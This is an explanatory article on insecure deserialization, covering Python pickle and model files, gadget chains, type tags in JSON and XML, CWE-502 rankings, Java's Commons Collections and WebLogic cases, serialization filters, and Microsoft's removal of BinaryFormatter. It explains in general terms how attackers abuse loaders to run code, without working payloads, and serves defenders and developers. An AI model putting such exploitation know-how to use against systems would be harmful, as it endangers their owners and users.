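# Insecure deserialization in programming languages, model files and agent state

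## How loading a file can run code

Insecure deserialization is a software flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from stored or transmitted bytes, and the contents of those bytes determine which code runs during the rebuilding. Anyone who can supply or alter the bytes can run code of their choice on the program's machine. When that person is an outsider, this is called remote code execution, one of the most serious things that can happen to a server. The flaw occurs in Java, .NET, PHP, Ruby, Python and JavaScript. It also matters in AI, because many developers share trained models in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers.

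### Whole objects and plain values

A running program keeps its data as objects. Each object has values and a class, the code that defines what the object holds and what the program can do with it. Objects often point to other objects. They all disappear when the program stops. To save them or send them to another machine, the program has to write them out as bytes (serialization). That program or another one can later rebuild the objects from those bytes (deserialization).

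A programmer can save an object by hand by picking out the values that matter, writing them to a text file, and writing matching code that reads them back. This is tedious, and the code needs revising whenever the classes change. Many languages therefore provide a way to store a whole object, along with everything it points to, in one call. Batchelder, in *Pickle's nine flaws*, explains that Python's version, pickle, is attractive because it needs no schema (an advance description of the data) and handles arbitrary objects.

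Take a library's record of a loan. In JSON, a data-only format, the record might look like this:

```
{"title": "Middlemarch", "due": "2026-12-05"}
```

A program that reads this line gets two labelled pieces of text. JSON has no type for dates, so the program has to know that the second text is a date and convert it. If the text turns out to be nonsense, the conversion fails in the program's own code, where the programmer can deal with it. The same record in an object format amounts to something like this, in plain words:

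```
find the class "date" in the module "datetime"
call it with the stored day
find the class "Loan" in the module "library"
make a Loan with the title "Middlemarch" and that date
```

Here the program gets back a finished loan with a real date inside, and the programmer has written no conversion code. But the file now determines which classes are used, whereas with JSON the reading program does. The file holds only the names of the classes and the values for the objects, so the code of the classes must already be on the loading machine.

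*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the formats for trained models into data-based and code-based ones. The division is not perfectly sharp. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) ties a format's security to the range of operations it allows at load time. Safetensors, which holds only a model's numbers, needs very few, while pickle permits nearly anything. The model formats ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel fall in between because they allow operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks.

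### The pickle machine

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for a long time it was the default way to save models in PyTorch, the main library for training them. A pickle file is a program for a small interpreter, which Python's developers call the "pickle machine" in a source-code comment. The interpreter carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches a stop instruction.

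The machine keeps objects on a stack and in a memo. Instructions put objects on top of the stack and take them off again. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the file needs more than once, so that two loans can both point to the same borrower. Here is roughly what happens when Python loads a pickle of the date 5 December 2026, leaving out the header and the memo.

| Instruction, in plain words | On the stack afterwards |
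|---|---|
| Put the texts "datetime" and "date" on the stack | two texts |
| Take both texts, import "date" from the module "datetime", put it on the stack | the class `date` |
| Put four stored bytes on the stack: 7, 234, 12, 5 | the class, the bytes |
| Take the bytes and wrap them as an argument | the class, the argument |
| Take the class and the argument, call the one with the other, put the result on the stack | a date |
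| Stop and return the top of the stack | nothing |

The four bytes encode the date. The first two give the year, 7 × 256 + 234 = 2026, and the other two give the month and day. Python includes a tool that prints such an instruction list without running it. The tool can also add a short description of each instruction, according to documentation hosted by Chromium.

The developers' comment notes that, for the most part, the machine has no loops, conditions, arithmetic or function calls. But its import and call instructions can run functions from the rest of Python, and those functions can do all of these things.

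A loader also cannot simply refuse to import and call functions, because ordinary objects depend on this. Kellas and colleagues explain that a class may define a special method that runs when an object is saved and returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file, and the pickle machine calls the function when the file is loaded. Their example of a legitimate use is a class of tensors, the grids of numbers that make up a model, whose method returns a function that reads the numbers back from a separate file.

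Loading a pickle file is dangerous because the file's contents determine which function is called. In the example, it was a class that makes dates. A plain pickle load has no record of what the program expected, so if a file names a function that starts other programs or sends data over the network, the machine imports that function and calls it with whatever arguments the file supplies. The call happens during loading, so carefully inspecting the finished object afterwards can't prevent it.

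Calling a function is the most direct route to harm, but Qin and colleagues also count instructions that import something or alter an existing object as sensitive. The altered object need not come from the file. It can be one that already exists in the running program, which may then misbehave long after the load has finished.

### Gadget chains and type tags

In some object formats, unlike in pickle, a file can name classes and fill in their values but cannot directly call a function. Attackers get around this limit with gadget chains.

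Many classes have methods that run automatically when a loader restores an object, for example to reopen a connection or recompute a total. These methods act on the object's stored values, which come from the file. Suppose one class's restoring method calls a method on whatever object is in a certain field, and an unrelated class has a method of the same name that passes a stored value to a more powerful function. Neither class has a bug when used as intended, but a file that puts an object of the second class in that field produces behaviour that neither programmer intended. Real chains can involve more than two classes. The pieces of such a chain are called gadgets, and according to *CWE-502*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software flaw types, they are often found in libraries. A program's exposure therefore depends on all the code installed alongside it, including libraries it never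 uses itself.

Plain-looking text can be just as risky. Suppose the loan record gains one more field:

```
{"type": "library.Loan", "title": "Middlemarch", "due": "2026-12-05"}
```

Whether the new field is dangerous depends on how a program reads it. A program that treats the field as text is still reading plain data, but if a loader creates an object of whatever class the field names, the field has become a type tag and the JSON has become an object format. The same goes for XML, YAML and private network protocols. Apache ActiveMQ, a server that passes messages between programs, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2023-46604 (a CVE number identifies one published vulnerability). Attackers manipulated the class types in ActiveMQ's messages to run commands on the server, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Deserialization of Untrusted Data Capability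 Group*. They installed the Kinsing malware and cryptocurrency miners on Linux systems, and some tried to deploy ransomware.

### Why "only load files you trust" is hard to follow

Python's developers warn in the manual that the pickle module is "not secure", tell readers to load only data they trust, and suggest JSON for other data. The official tutorial for beginners was slower to include a warning. In 2013 a user complained, in the bug report *Tutorial recommends pickle module without any warning of insecurity*, that the tutorial recommended pickle, and even mentioned sending pickles to other machines over a network, with no warning about the risk.

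Users who have seen the warning still have to decide which files to trust, and model files mostly come from strangers. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted more than 1.8 million when Kellas and colleagues wrote. Researchers have found malicious pickles there that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control. A well-known publisher is some reassurance, but the pickle format itself doesn't show whether a file is malicious, since major companies use it too. Kellas and colleagues counted over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel that were available only as pickles.

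One of the researchers' cases shows how much work it takes to check a model properly. A model for finding names in English text, built with the flair library, had over a million downloads. It needs functions that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks, so flair turns that loader off. Hugging Face's scanner flagged some of the file's imports as suspicious. The researchers reviewed the file's operations by hand, then read flair's source code to see whether those operations belonged there. They did, and the model was harmless. Very few users will do this, and they would have to repeat it for every model.

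The same problem arises, less obviously, when a program loads objects that it saved to a shared database itself. Loading them is safe only if everyone who can write to that database is trustworthy, including other applications, administrators, a backup job, and anyone who has broken into one of these. Python's warning covers this case because it also rules out data that someone could have tampered with, but that clause is easy to miss. A person who could otherwise only change a few records can run code on whichever machine loads them.

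A program can also check data too late. In an example from MITRE, a program receives a login token, unpickles it, and only then verifies its signature. The check is sound, but any instructions in the token have already run.

### CWE-502 and its share of real attacks

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has listed these flaws since 2006 as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". It defines the weakness as deserializing untrusted data "without sufficiently ensuring that the resulting data will be valid". For object formats, this definition slightly understates the problem, since the harm can come before there is any resulting data to validate.

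Each year MITRE ranks types of software flaw by how many published vulnerabilities they cause and how severe these are on average, using CVSS scores from 0 to 10. The latest edition, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), ranks CWE-502 15th, up from 16th the year before. CWE-502 has been in every edition since 2019.

Insecure deserialization (CWE-502) ranks higher among flaws that attackers actually use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the same scoring to 182 of its entries, from June 2024 to June 2025, and ranks CWE-502 5th, with 11 vulnerabilities, or about 6%. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* shows that it also ranked 5th the year before. *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026),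 by the security firm Cyble, attributes 14 of the 245 vulnerabilities that CISA added in calendar 2025 to deserialization, again about 6%. Only operating-system command injection accounts for more, with 18. Of the 24 that CISA linked to ransomware, three have deserialization in their titles. They affect Microsoft SharePoint, Fortra's file-transfer product GoAnywhere and SonicWall's SMA1000 appliances.

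The difference between 5th and 2nd place means little, because the two counts cover different periods and MITRE weighs severity while Cyble only counts. The jump from 15th to 5th is more informative. MITRE suggests general reasons why a flaw type might rank higher among exploited vulnerabilities, such as being easy to exploit or giving attackers something they especially want, like code execution. Deserialization flaws do offer code execution. The 6% may be a bit low, because MITRE cannot match a vulnerability to a flaw type when the public description has too little detail.

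### What programmers can do, and what each measure leaves exposed

The lightest measure is to scan files before anyone loads them. A pickle scanner typically has a denylist of dangerous functions and reports any file that uses one. It misses functions that are not on the list, and Kellas and colleagues add that a file may reach a listed function indirectly. Scanners also flag harmless files, as happened with the flair model, and users who see many false warnings probably stop reading them. An application firewall can screen network traffic in a similar way. MITRE rates this as moderately effective and regards it as an emergency measure for code that an organisation cannot fix itself.

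A restricted loader reads the object format but builds only what is on an allowlist, so it rejects an unfamiliar function instead of running it. This is much stronger than a blocklist, but it has three weaknesses. The permitted classes may form a gadget chain. MITRE recommends allowlists but warns that people keep discovering new gadgets, so a list alone is not enough. The loader may also have bugs. Finally, it refuses some legitimate files, which gives users and library authors a reason to turn it off.

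An optional safe loader mainly helps people who already know about the danger, so a project may make it the default. This protects people who load files without specifying a loader, but not those who use old versions or whose code explicitly selects the old behaviour.

Replacing the format addresses the cause, because a file that can hold only numbers and text cannot name a function to run. MITRE recommends filling a new object with the values instead of deserializing an old one, so that the data passes through the program's own checks. Pickle tends to skip those checks, and Batchelder lists among its flaws that loading does not call a class's usual setup method. When someone converts a model to safetensors, however, the pickle copy often stays next to the new file. If a program needs code along with its data, the code will also have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a file that nobody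 has thought to restrict.

The most drastic step is for the maintainers to delete the unsafe loader, so that new programs cannot call it by accident. This causes problems for people with old data and old programs, who may stay on the last version that still works or bring back the loader from a separate package. Either way, they keep the flaw, possibly without security updates.

Signing keeps the file format but limits who can write files that the program will accept. Python's developers and MITRE both suggest HMAC, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the program verifies the checksum before loading, it can reject any file altered by someone without the key. This works well for the database example. It is less useful for a stranger's model, because a signature proves who published the file but not that it is safe. Anyone who steals the key can also sign a malicious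 file.

Isolation is meant to limit the damage from a malicious file by loading it in a sealed environment with no passwords and no network access. Qin and colleagues used an isolated container to test files that Hugging Face had not successfully scanned. Hostile code still runs, so anything inside the container is exposed. If the results leave the container as a pickle, loading that pickle outside can also run hostile code.

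### Four tests of a transition

CISA has been pressing software makers to remove whole classes of flaw at the source, which also removes bugs that nobody has found yet. According to its latest review, from August 2026, attackers keep winning because vulnerabilities are treated as an endless queue of single fixes (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). About 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue come from flaw types that have been on MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019.

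For deserialization, this means moving from an unsafe format, loader or default to a safer one. Projects announce such moves fairly often, but an announcement is little evidence of whether the problem shrank. Four tests help determine whether it did.

1. Is the safe path what users get without asking? The relevant user is someone who copies the first example in the documentation and sets no options.

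2. Is the unsafe path gone, or can people reach it only by a deliberate step? It matters whose step it is. When flair switches off PyTorch's restricted loader, the library's maintainers have made a deliberate choice, but the person who downloads the model has not made one and may not know that there was a choice.

3. Has measured use moved? This is harder to read than it looks. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues set a similar popularity bar but took only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3%. It would be wrong to call this a fall from 45% to 9% in a little over a year, because the later study left out all the older models. It does suggest that people publishing new models have largely moved on. Kellas and colleagues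 also found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising, so old files can keep a format in heavy use well after most authors have abandoned it.

4. Have new flaws of the same kind become rare? This is the test closest to what anyone actually cares about, and the slowest to give an answer. A rise in reported flaws may only mean that more people are looking. A fall may mean that attackers have moved to a neighbouring file or loader which the transition did not touch, so the count has to take in the neighbours as well.

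## Java object serialization and its filters

Java has had a built-in format for storing objects since version 1.1, which Sun Microsystems released in 1997. *Discover the secrets of the Java Serialization API* (Greanier, 2000) recommended it as a way for objects to outlast the program that made them. To make a class storable, its author declares it "Serializable". Eckel explains in *Thinking in Java* that this declaration is only a flag and requires no further code. Sun added the declaration to many of Java's own classes in version 1.1, so programs could store most ordinary data straight away.

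Java serialization mattered most on networks. Remote Method Invocation (RMI), Java's system for remote calls, lets a program call a method on an object on another machine. The arguments and results travel as serialized objects, which is why O'Reilly's *Object Serialization* calls serialization critical to RMI. Application servers, which run companies' Java applications, used serialization for remote calls and for sessions, the server's records of logged-in users. A server may write a session to disk or copy it to a second machine so that the user stays logged in if the first machine fails. According to InfoQ (2015), a number of servers also rebuilt objects from cookies, so anyone able to send a web request could send them an object.

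*Towards Better Serialization*, an exploratory paper from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, argues that the language would probably not have become dominant without the convenience of serialization.

A Java program that receives one of the library loans from the previous section might contain this line:

```
Loan loan = (Loan) in.readObject();
```

Java checks the `(Loan)` cast only after `readObject` returns. By then, `readObject` has built whatever objects the incoming stream names, using any serializable class the program can find, and has run the methods that restore them. If the result isn't a loan, the program stops with an error, but any gadget chain in the stream has already run.

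### Commons Collections

On 28 January 2015, Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence gave a talk at AppSec California, a security conference, about attacks on deserialization in several languages. They had found Java gadget chains in widely used libraries. Eckenfels and Gregory, writing for the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains one of those libraries, called this a major finding of the talk.

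The library was Apache Commons Collections, which adds kinds of lists and tables to Java, along with small helper classes. Some of the helpers represent an operation to perform on each item of a collection. One of them calls a method whose name it stores as a value. This is useful when a programmer sets the name, but when the helper is loaded from a serialized stream, whoever wrote the stream sets it.

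The talk had little effect on software makers until 6 November, when Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security (2015) published working attacks on the newest versions of five products. Three were application servers (Oracle's WebLogic, IBM's WebSphere and Red Hat's JBoss), and the other two were Jenkins, which automates software builds, and OpenNMS, which monitors networks. None of the attacks required a login. All five products included Commons Collections, and FoxGlove Security warned that many companies' own applications had the same problem. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, later added Unify's OpenScape telephone software to the list. Nobody had warned the library's maintainers before Breen published, according to Apache Commons, and no patch existed.

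People disagreed about whose flaw it was. MITRE's team for assigning CVE numbers wrote in *Assign CVE for common-collections remote code execution on deserialisation flaw* (2015) that it had no plans to give Commons Collections one. WebLogic did get a number, CVE-2015-4852. This seems to put the blame in the right place, since the helper class works as intended and the danger comes from rebuilding objects sent by a stranger. It was less helpful for fixing the problem, because one change to the library could protect thousands of programs whose developers might never fix their own code.

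Apache made that change anyway. Version 3.2.2 of the library blocked deserialization of the risky helpers by default, though a program could re-enable it, and version 4.1 removed the ability altogether. Both changes worked within the library.

Updates to Commons Collections did not solve the problem, partly because a Java application usually carries its own copy of each library. A company could have dozens of copies of Commons Collections, many of them inside products that only the vendor could update. More fundamentally, Commons Collections had supplied only the gadgets. An upgraded server still deserialized untrusted data, and any other library might supply gadgets too. InfoQ's report on FoxGlove Security's findings already named Groovy and Spring, both very common.

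### WebLogic's denylist

Oracle could not stop WebLogic from accepting serialized objects because customers' applications depended on T3, WebLogic's own protocol for remote calls. SAINT's *Oracle WebLogic Apache Commons library deserialization vulnerability* (2015) describes the first attack as sending a crafted object inside a T3 request. Oracle's fix added a denylist of classes that WebLogic would refuse to deserialize from such a request, including the risky ones from Commons Collections.

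Researchers then went looking for classes that Oracle had not listed.

| Oracle's fix | Flaw | What the existing denylist had missed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | CVE-2016-0638 | A WebLogic class that opened a second stream inside the first, where the denylist did not apply |
| July 2016 | CVE-2016-3510 | Another WebLogic class that did much the same |
| January 2017 | CVE-2017-3248 | RMI classes that made the server fetch a further stream from another machine |
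| April 2018 | CVE-2018-2628 | A variation on those RMI classes |
| July 2018 | CVE-2018-2893 | One more variation |
| January 2020 | CVE-2020-2555 | Gadgets in Coherence, an Oracle library that comes with WebLogic |
| April 2020 | CVE-2020-2883 | Other Coherence classes with the same result |

A similar series of vulnerabilities affected WebLogic's web services code, which reads XML through a Java component that can call methods by design. Oracle fixed CVE-2017-10271 in October 2017. In April 2019 it issued an emergency patch for CVE-2019-2725, which attackers used to install ransomware. CVE-2019-2729 followed two months later.

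None of these patches was obviously careless. A denylist has to include every harmful class in WebLogic, Java itself and all the libraries alongside them, because an attacker needs only one that is missing. Oracle also couldn't know which libraries its customers would add. It later gave administrators the option of an allowlist, but each customer has to work out which classes its applications use.

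### Type tags in JSON and XML

ADTmag's *Removing Serialization from Java Is a 'Long-Term Goal' at Oracle* (2018) reports that Reinhold, Java's chief architect, advised programmers to use JSON or XML instead of Java serialization. This is good advice if the JSON or XML holds only data, but with two popular Java libraries it often held more than data.

Jackson converts Java objects to JSON and back. Normally the program states which class it wants, and Jackson fills in the fields. This doesn't work when a field can hold several kinds of object, such as a loan record whose item may be a book or a film. Jackson therefore offered a setting called default typing, which adds type tags to the JSON. It was off unless a programmer turned it on, but then whoever wrote the JSON could choose the class. Because Jackson doesn't use Java's own object format, attackers needed different gadgets, which are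 classes that do something harmful when Jackson creates them or sets their fields, and they found many. After CVE-2017-7525, Jackson's maintainers kept adding classes to a denylist. Dozens more CVEs followed over the next few years, most of them for one more unlisted class. Every Jackson user got warnings about these CVEs, including the majority who had never turned on default typing.

Jackson 2.10, released in September 2019, added a way to turn on default typing that requires the programmer to supply a validator, in effect an allowlist of permitted classes. The maintainers deprecated the old setting but left it working, so existing programs kept using it until someone edited them.

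XStream, which converts objects to XML, was more exposed from the start because it normally relied on type tags. It could store almost any object without preparation, and it used the names of the XML elements to decide which classes to build. After a report of remote code execution, CVE-2013-7285, its maintainers added a security framework in 2014 that let a program set up an allowlist. Few programs probably did so, since everything worked without it. From 2017 XStream printed a warning when a program had not set up the framework, but the default was still a denylist, and people kept finding new flaws. In August 2021, version 1.4.18 fixed 14 reported vulnerabilities and made an allowlist the default, so a program now has to name its own classes before XStream will build them.

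Products that contained an older XStream did not benefit. In October 2022, VMware had to patch one of those 14 flaws in its NSX network software, more than a year after XStream had fixed it, and in March 2023 CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Type tags also remain popular with new projects. LangChain, a framework for AI applications, has used them in its JSON.

The most recent case is FastJson, a JSON library from the Chinese company Alibaba. Attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-16723 in July 2026, mostly against American organisations in industries including finance, healthcare and retail. SC Media's *Hackers exploit FastJson vulnerability for remote code execution* (2026) traces the flaw to the code that works out which type to build. It can be exploited in applications packaged in the most common way for Spring Boot, a widely used Java framework. The flaw affects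 versions 1.2.68 to 1.2.83, which Alibaba no longer actively maintains, and no fix was available. Users could turn on SafeMode or move to a successor, fastjson2, which starts from an allowlist.

### Serialization filters

While library authors were dealing with type tags, the developers of Java added a general defence against hostile streams in Java's own format. OpenJDK's *JEP 290* (2016), a formal proposal for a change to Java, describes the defence, which was released in Java 9. Oracle then added it to Java 6, 7 and 8, according to InfoQ's *Object Deserialisation Filters Backported from Java 9* (2017). The backports mattered because many companies stay on old versions for years.

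A filter is code that Java calls while it reads a stream. Before Java builds each object, it passes the object's class to the filter, which can accept it, reject it or return "undecided". Java also passes the length of each array, the number of bytes and object references read so far, and how deeply the objects are nested. By limiting these, a filter can stop a stream designed to exhaust the machine's memory. The filter does not receive the values inside the objects or any later part of the stream, so it can only check classes one at a time and cannot recognise a harmful arrangement of permitted classes.

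Programmers can write a filter as code and attach it to a particular stream. Alternatively, whoever runs the program can set one filter for the whole process, on the command line or in a configuration file, as a list of patterns:

```
example.*;java.base/*;!*
```

Java tries the patterns from left to right. This list accepts classes from the package `example` and everything in Java's core module, and its last pattern rejects the rest. That pattern is easy to forget, but without it the filter would return "undecided" for any other class, and Java would build the object.

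JEP 290 defines no policy on which classes are acceptable and explicitly leaves that decision to others. The process-wide filter applies only if someone has configured one. Java has a few built-in filters for RMI, but Oracle's *Serialization Filtering* offers them only as a starting point. For most purposes, then, a Java program with default settings accepts the same classes as it did in 1997.

OpenJDK's *JEP 415* (2021) describes further problems with both kinds of filter. The programmer who opens a stream must set its filter, so an application's author cannot impose one on a library that somebody else wrote. The process-wide filter covers every library, but one list has to serve them all. It is usually either too loose, because it must permit everything that any library needs, or so strict that something breaks.

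JEP 415, delivered in Java 17, lets an application supply a function called a filter factory. Java calls this function whenever any code, including code in libraries and in Java itself, opens a deserialization stream, and the function returns a filter for that stream. For example, it might return a narrow allowlist when a reporting library reads its cache and a different one when a remote call comes in. The proposal recommends allowlists, and denylists only where an allowlist isn't practical. An application without a factory falls back on the process-wide filter, "if one was configured".

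The filter mechanism can express almost any sensible rule, but it does not provide a safe default and so fails the first of the four tests. Java's developers did not set a strict default because they cannot know which classes a given application needs, and it would have broken a vast amount of working software. New frameworks don't have that problem. Helidon, a set of Java libraries for building web services, uses the same filters but forbids all deserialization except for classes that the application lists. Helidon's *JEP-290* explains that Helidon always adds the reject-everything pattern at the end, in case the application's author has left it out.

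In *New candidate JEP*, a reply to the 2021 proposal, Firmstone (2021) called filters a design mistake and a game of whack-a-mole. He wanted a setting that turned serialization off completely and that nothing could change while the program ran. A process-wide filter that contains only the final pattern above comes close, but code that opens a stream can replace that filter with its own unless the application has installed a factory to prevent it.

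### Attacks in 2026

Attackers still find servers that rebuild serialized objects sent by anyone who connects. CVE-2026-20131 is a flaw in the web interface of Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center, which organisations use to control their firewalls. It let an outsider without a login run Java code with full control of the machine, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Hive Pro's *CVE-2026-20131*. Cisco disclosed the flaw on 4 March 2026, but a ransomware gang called Interlock had been exploiting it since 26 January.

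SC Media's *Interlock ransomware targeting of max severity Cisco FMC zero-day precedes disclosure* describes what the Interlock gang did after a break-in. It fetched tools onto the machine, including a script for mapping the victim's Windows computers and custom programs for remote control. The deserialization flaw gave the gang a foothold on the machine that manages the victim's defences, and for five weeks customers had no patch or public warning. CISA's entry, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-20131* (2026) reproduces, dates from 19 March and sets a deadline of 22 March for the fix.

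In November 2026 attackers were exploiting Apache Roller, a blogging platform written in Java. Roller accepts posts through XML-RPC, an old protocol for sending remote calls as XML. The standard protocol allows only a few plain data types, but Roller also accepted vendor extensions that could carry serialized Java objects. The check on who had sent the request came too late, as with MITRE's login token, because Roller had already deserialized the objects. Outsiders could therefore run code on the server, and the flaw, CVE-2026-129448, has a severity score of 9.8. Intruder's *CVE-2026-129448* (2026) reports, from Apache's description, that administrators who had turned XML-RPC off in Roller's settings were still exposed, because older versions deserialized the request before checking that setting. Version 6.1.6 disables the extension types.

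CISA added the Roller flaw to its list on 20 November, together with one in SAP's NetWeaver portal, CVE-2025-42884, which SAP had fixed a year earlier. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Critical VMware, Cisco, and Apache Flaws as Espionage Attacks Emerge* (2026) gives the SAP flaw a severity of only 6.5 and describes it as a failure to clean up query input. But Juan Pablo Perez-Etchegoyen of Onapsis, the firm that discovered it, said attackers could use it to run code through deserialization, so a count based on official flaw types would miss it.

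### The architects' verdict and the replacement

Reinhold, one of the people responsible for Java, called serialization "a horrible mistake in 1997" at a conference in 2018 and said that some of his colleagues had tried to stop it at the time. He guessed that it had been involved in a third of all Java vulnerabilities, possibly over half. The estimate was off the cuff, but he was in a good position to make one. He said that removing the feature was a long-term goal but gave no date.

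*Towards Better Serialization* attributes the problem to how Java deserialization creates objects. A Java class normally has constructors, which set up a new object and check its values. The constructor for a loan, for example, might require the due date to come after the lending date. Deserialization skips the class's own constructors and puts values from the stream directly into the fields, including private ones. Every serializable class therefore has, in effect, a second constructor that does not appear in its source code. Anyone who can supply a stream can use it, and it checks nothing unless the programmer has written the checks again by hand.

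The paper also argues that a new byte format would not fix the security problem. It lists more than 40 alternative Java libraries and notes that very few address the problem, since most aim at speed, flexibility or a different encoding. It proposes a narrower goal, "serialization of data, not objects". Class authors would specify how to take an object apart and how to rebuild it, and rebuilding would go through an ordinary constructor with its usual checks. Any format could then use the same code. This would not by itself stop a stream from naming an unexpected class, but it would remove the hidden mechanism that fills in that class's fields without calling its constructor.

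Removing the old feature is harder because so much software depends on it. In *Towards better serialization*, Java's language architect Goetz (2019) raised the possibility of keeping serialization but requiring programs to enable it with a startup option. This would change the default without removing the unsafe path.

The planned replacement for Java serialization is now called Marshalling, and Viktor Klang advocates for it at Oracle. In June 2025 a user asked Java's developers to label an old proposal, "Remove Serialization", as an April Fools' joke. The proposal was dated 1 April 2012 and argued, among other things, that Java was running out of version numbers for classes. Liang (2025), in *Explicitly mark JEP 154 / JDK-8046144 as April Fools joke*, replied from an Oracle address, without claiming to speak for the company, that he did not think it was a joke. He wrote that there was still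 a plan to remove serialization and that work on it would resume once Marshalling was available. Until then, the developers would make only the most critical fixes to serialization.

Inside Java's *Serialization 2 0* (2025), a notice from Oracle's Java team, describes Marshalling as simpler and safer, with planned support for many byte formats. In February 2026, Inside Java's *Java Serialization* (2026) still referred to work on a replacement. Oracle has given no release date. In October 2026, the team publicised a talk on its guidelines for secure Java code, which now include more on serialization (Inside Java, 2026).

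## .NET and the removal of BinaryFormatter

Between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft removed built-in object serialization in steps from the newer of the two branches of .NET, its platform for programs written mainly in C#. Java's developers have not yet removed theirs. The older branch, .NET Framework, dates from 2002 and runs only on Windows. The newer one began in 2016 as .NET Core, also runs on other systems, and dropped "Core" from its name with version 5.

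BinaryFormatter, which came with the first .NET Framework, works much like Java serialization. Programmers mark each class that can be serialized, and the data determines which of those classes a program instantiates. The program creates these objects before it can check what it has received.

### Why Microsoft gave up on fixing it

Microsoft's *BinaryFormatter security guide* compares loading BinaryFormatter data to launching the data as a program, and says the class is "insecure and can't be made secure". .NET's SerializationBinder, a rough counterpart to Java's filters, lets programmers control which classes a load may use, but the guide gives two reasons not to rely on it. Hostile data can hang or crash a program whatever the binder does, and Microsoft considers this by design and will not change it. An attacker may also find a new way past the binder, in which case Microsoft does not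 promise a patch and doubts that one would always be feasible.

When Microsoft announced the removal in August 2024, one reader thought it was weird to delete a whole feature instead of fixing a security issue. Microsoft replied that the problem was the design, not the implementation. The data determines which types the loader creates, and any serializer that works this way has the same problem. The .NET team had considered whether small breaking changes could make BinaryFormatter sound and concluded that they could not.

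An allowlist of a few simple classes would probably stop most attacks that run code, so the claim that BinaryFormatter "can't be made secure" may sound too strong. But a program that needs only those classes has little reason to use BinaryFormatter.

The security guide advises against BinaryFormatter even for data that seems trustworthy. In one example, a company server accepts BinaryFormatter data only from employees' computers, and malware on one of those computers can take over the server. In another, a game uses BinaryFormatter for its save files, and an attacker emails a save file to the game's support staff and asks them to open it.

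### From warning to removal

Microsoft left BinaryFormatter out of .NET Core 1.0 because it already knew the risks. In DevClass' *Microsoft makes breaking change in .NET 9 for security*, Barry Dorrans, a security manager at Microsoft, says that someone then published its .NET Framework code as a package, and large customers complained to Microsoft's management by email that they couldn't move to the new platform without BinaryFormatter. Microsoft put it back, in version 2.0 by its own account.

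The second attempt went more slowly. Microsoft published a plan in 2020 and then tightened the restrictions over four years.

| Version | What changed | How a program could keep using BinaryFormatter |
|---|---|---|
| .NET 5 (November 2020) | The compiler warned about it, and web applications got an error when they called it | Suppress the warning; for web applications, change a project setting |
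| .NET 7 (November 2022) | The compiler's warning became an error | Suppress the error or change the setting |
| .NET 8 (November 2023) | Nearly all programs got an error when they called it, except those built with Windows Forms or WPF, Microsoft's two toolkits for desktop programs | Change the setting |
| .NET 9 (November 2024) | Every call failed, whatever the setting | Install a separate package and change the setting |

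Microsoft's *BinaryFormatter serialization methods are obsolete and prohibited in ASP.NET apps* explains the .NET 5 change as an effort to wind down use of the class. Microsoft prohibited the methods in web applications first, presumably because strangers can send them data.

The compiler's warnings and errors did not stop every use of BinaryFormatter. According to Microsoft's *BinaryFormatter serialization APIs produce compiler errors*, the .NET 7 change affected only code that called BinaryFormatter directly. A desktop program could still use a precompiled library, and the library's calls to BinaryFormatter would work. The same document states that in web applications .NET blocked every call at run time, including calls from libraries.

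.NET 8 extended that stronger block to most other programs. Microsoft's *BinaryFormatter disabled across most project types* notes that before the change, a console program could suppress the compiler error and keep using BinaryFormatter. Microsoft's reason for the last step, in .NET 9, was that BinaryFormatter is "an insecure format and the cause of many security bugs".

### What developers got instead

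Microsoft's *BinaryFormatter migration guide* recommends four serializers. System.Text.Json writes JSON, DataContractSerializer writes XML, and MessagePack and protobuf-net write compact binary data. Microsoft thinks DataContractSerializer is probably the easiest to switch to, because it recognises the `[Serializable]` attribute that BinaryFormatter used.

A new serializer doesn't help with files that already exist, so Microsoft also wrote NrbfDecoder, which reads the old format without creating any of the objects the files describe. Given an old loan record, it would return a generic record with the class name "Loan" and a list of named values. The program can check the name, take out the title and the date, and create a new loan through the ordinary constructor. If the file names some other class, the program receives that name only as text. This makes the old format nearly data-only for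 the program that reads it. Java offers nothing as direct for its own old files.

The last option is a package that restores BinaryFormatter along with its vulnerabilities. Microsoft does not support it and calls it a stopgap. Only the application has to include the package for all its libraries to be able to use BinaryFormatter again. This makes the unsafe path a deliberate step, as the second of the four tests requires, but the application's author takes that step for all the libraries, including some the author may never have looked at.

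### The cost of moving

ClojureCLR, a version of the Clojure programming language for .NET, has 117 classes marked as serializable, 44 of which have custom serialization code. Its maintainer, who posts as dmiller (2024), gave these figures when weighing a new serializer against the unsupported package. ClojureCLR is now listed among the projects that depend on the package.

Some projects learned about the problem only when they upgraded. On 13 November 2024, the day after .NET 9 came out, a developer was trying to find out why a site built on Optimizely's commercial web platform no longer started. The forum thread *[.NET 9] PlatformNotSupportedException* (2024) describes redoing the upgrade one group of packages at a time. The error appeared with the platform's online-shopping component, so the developer could not just rewrite the code responsible.

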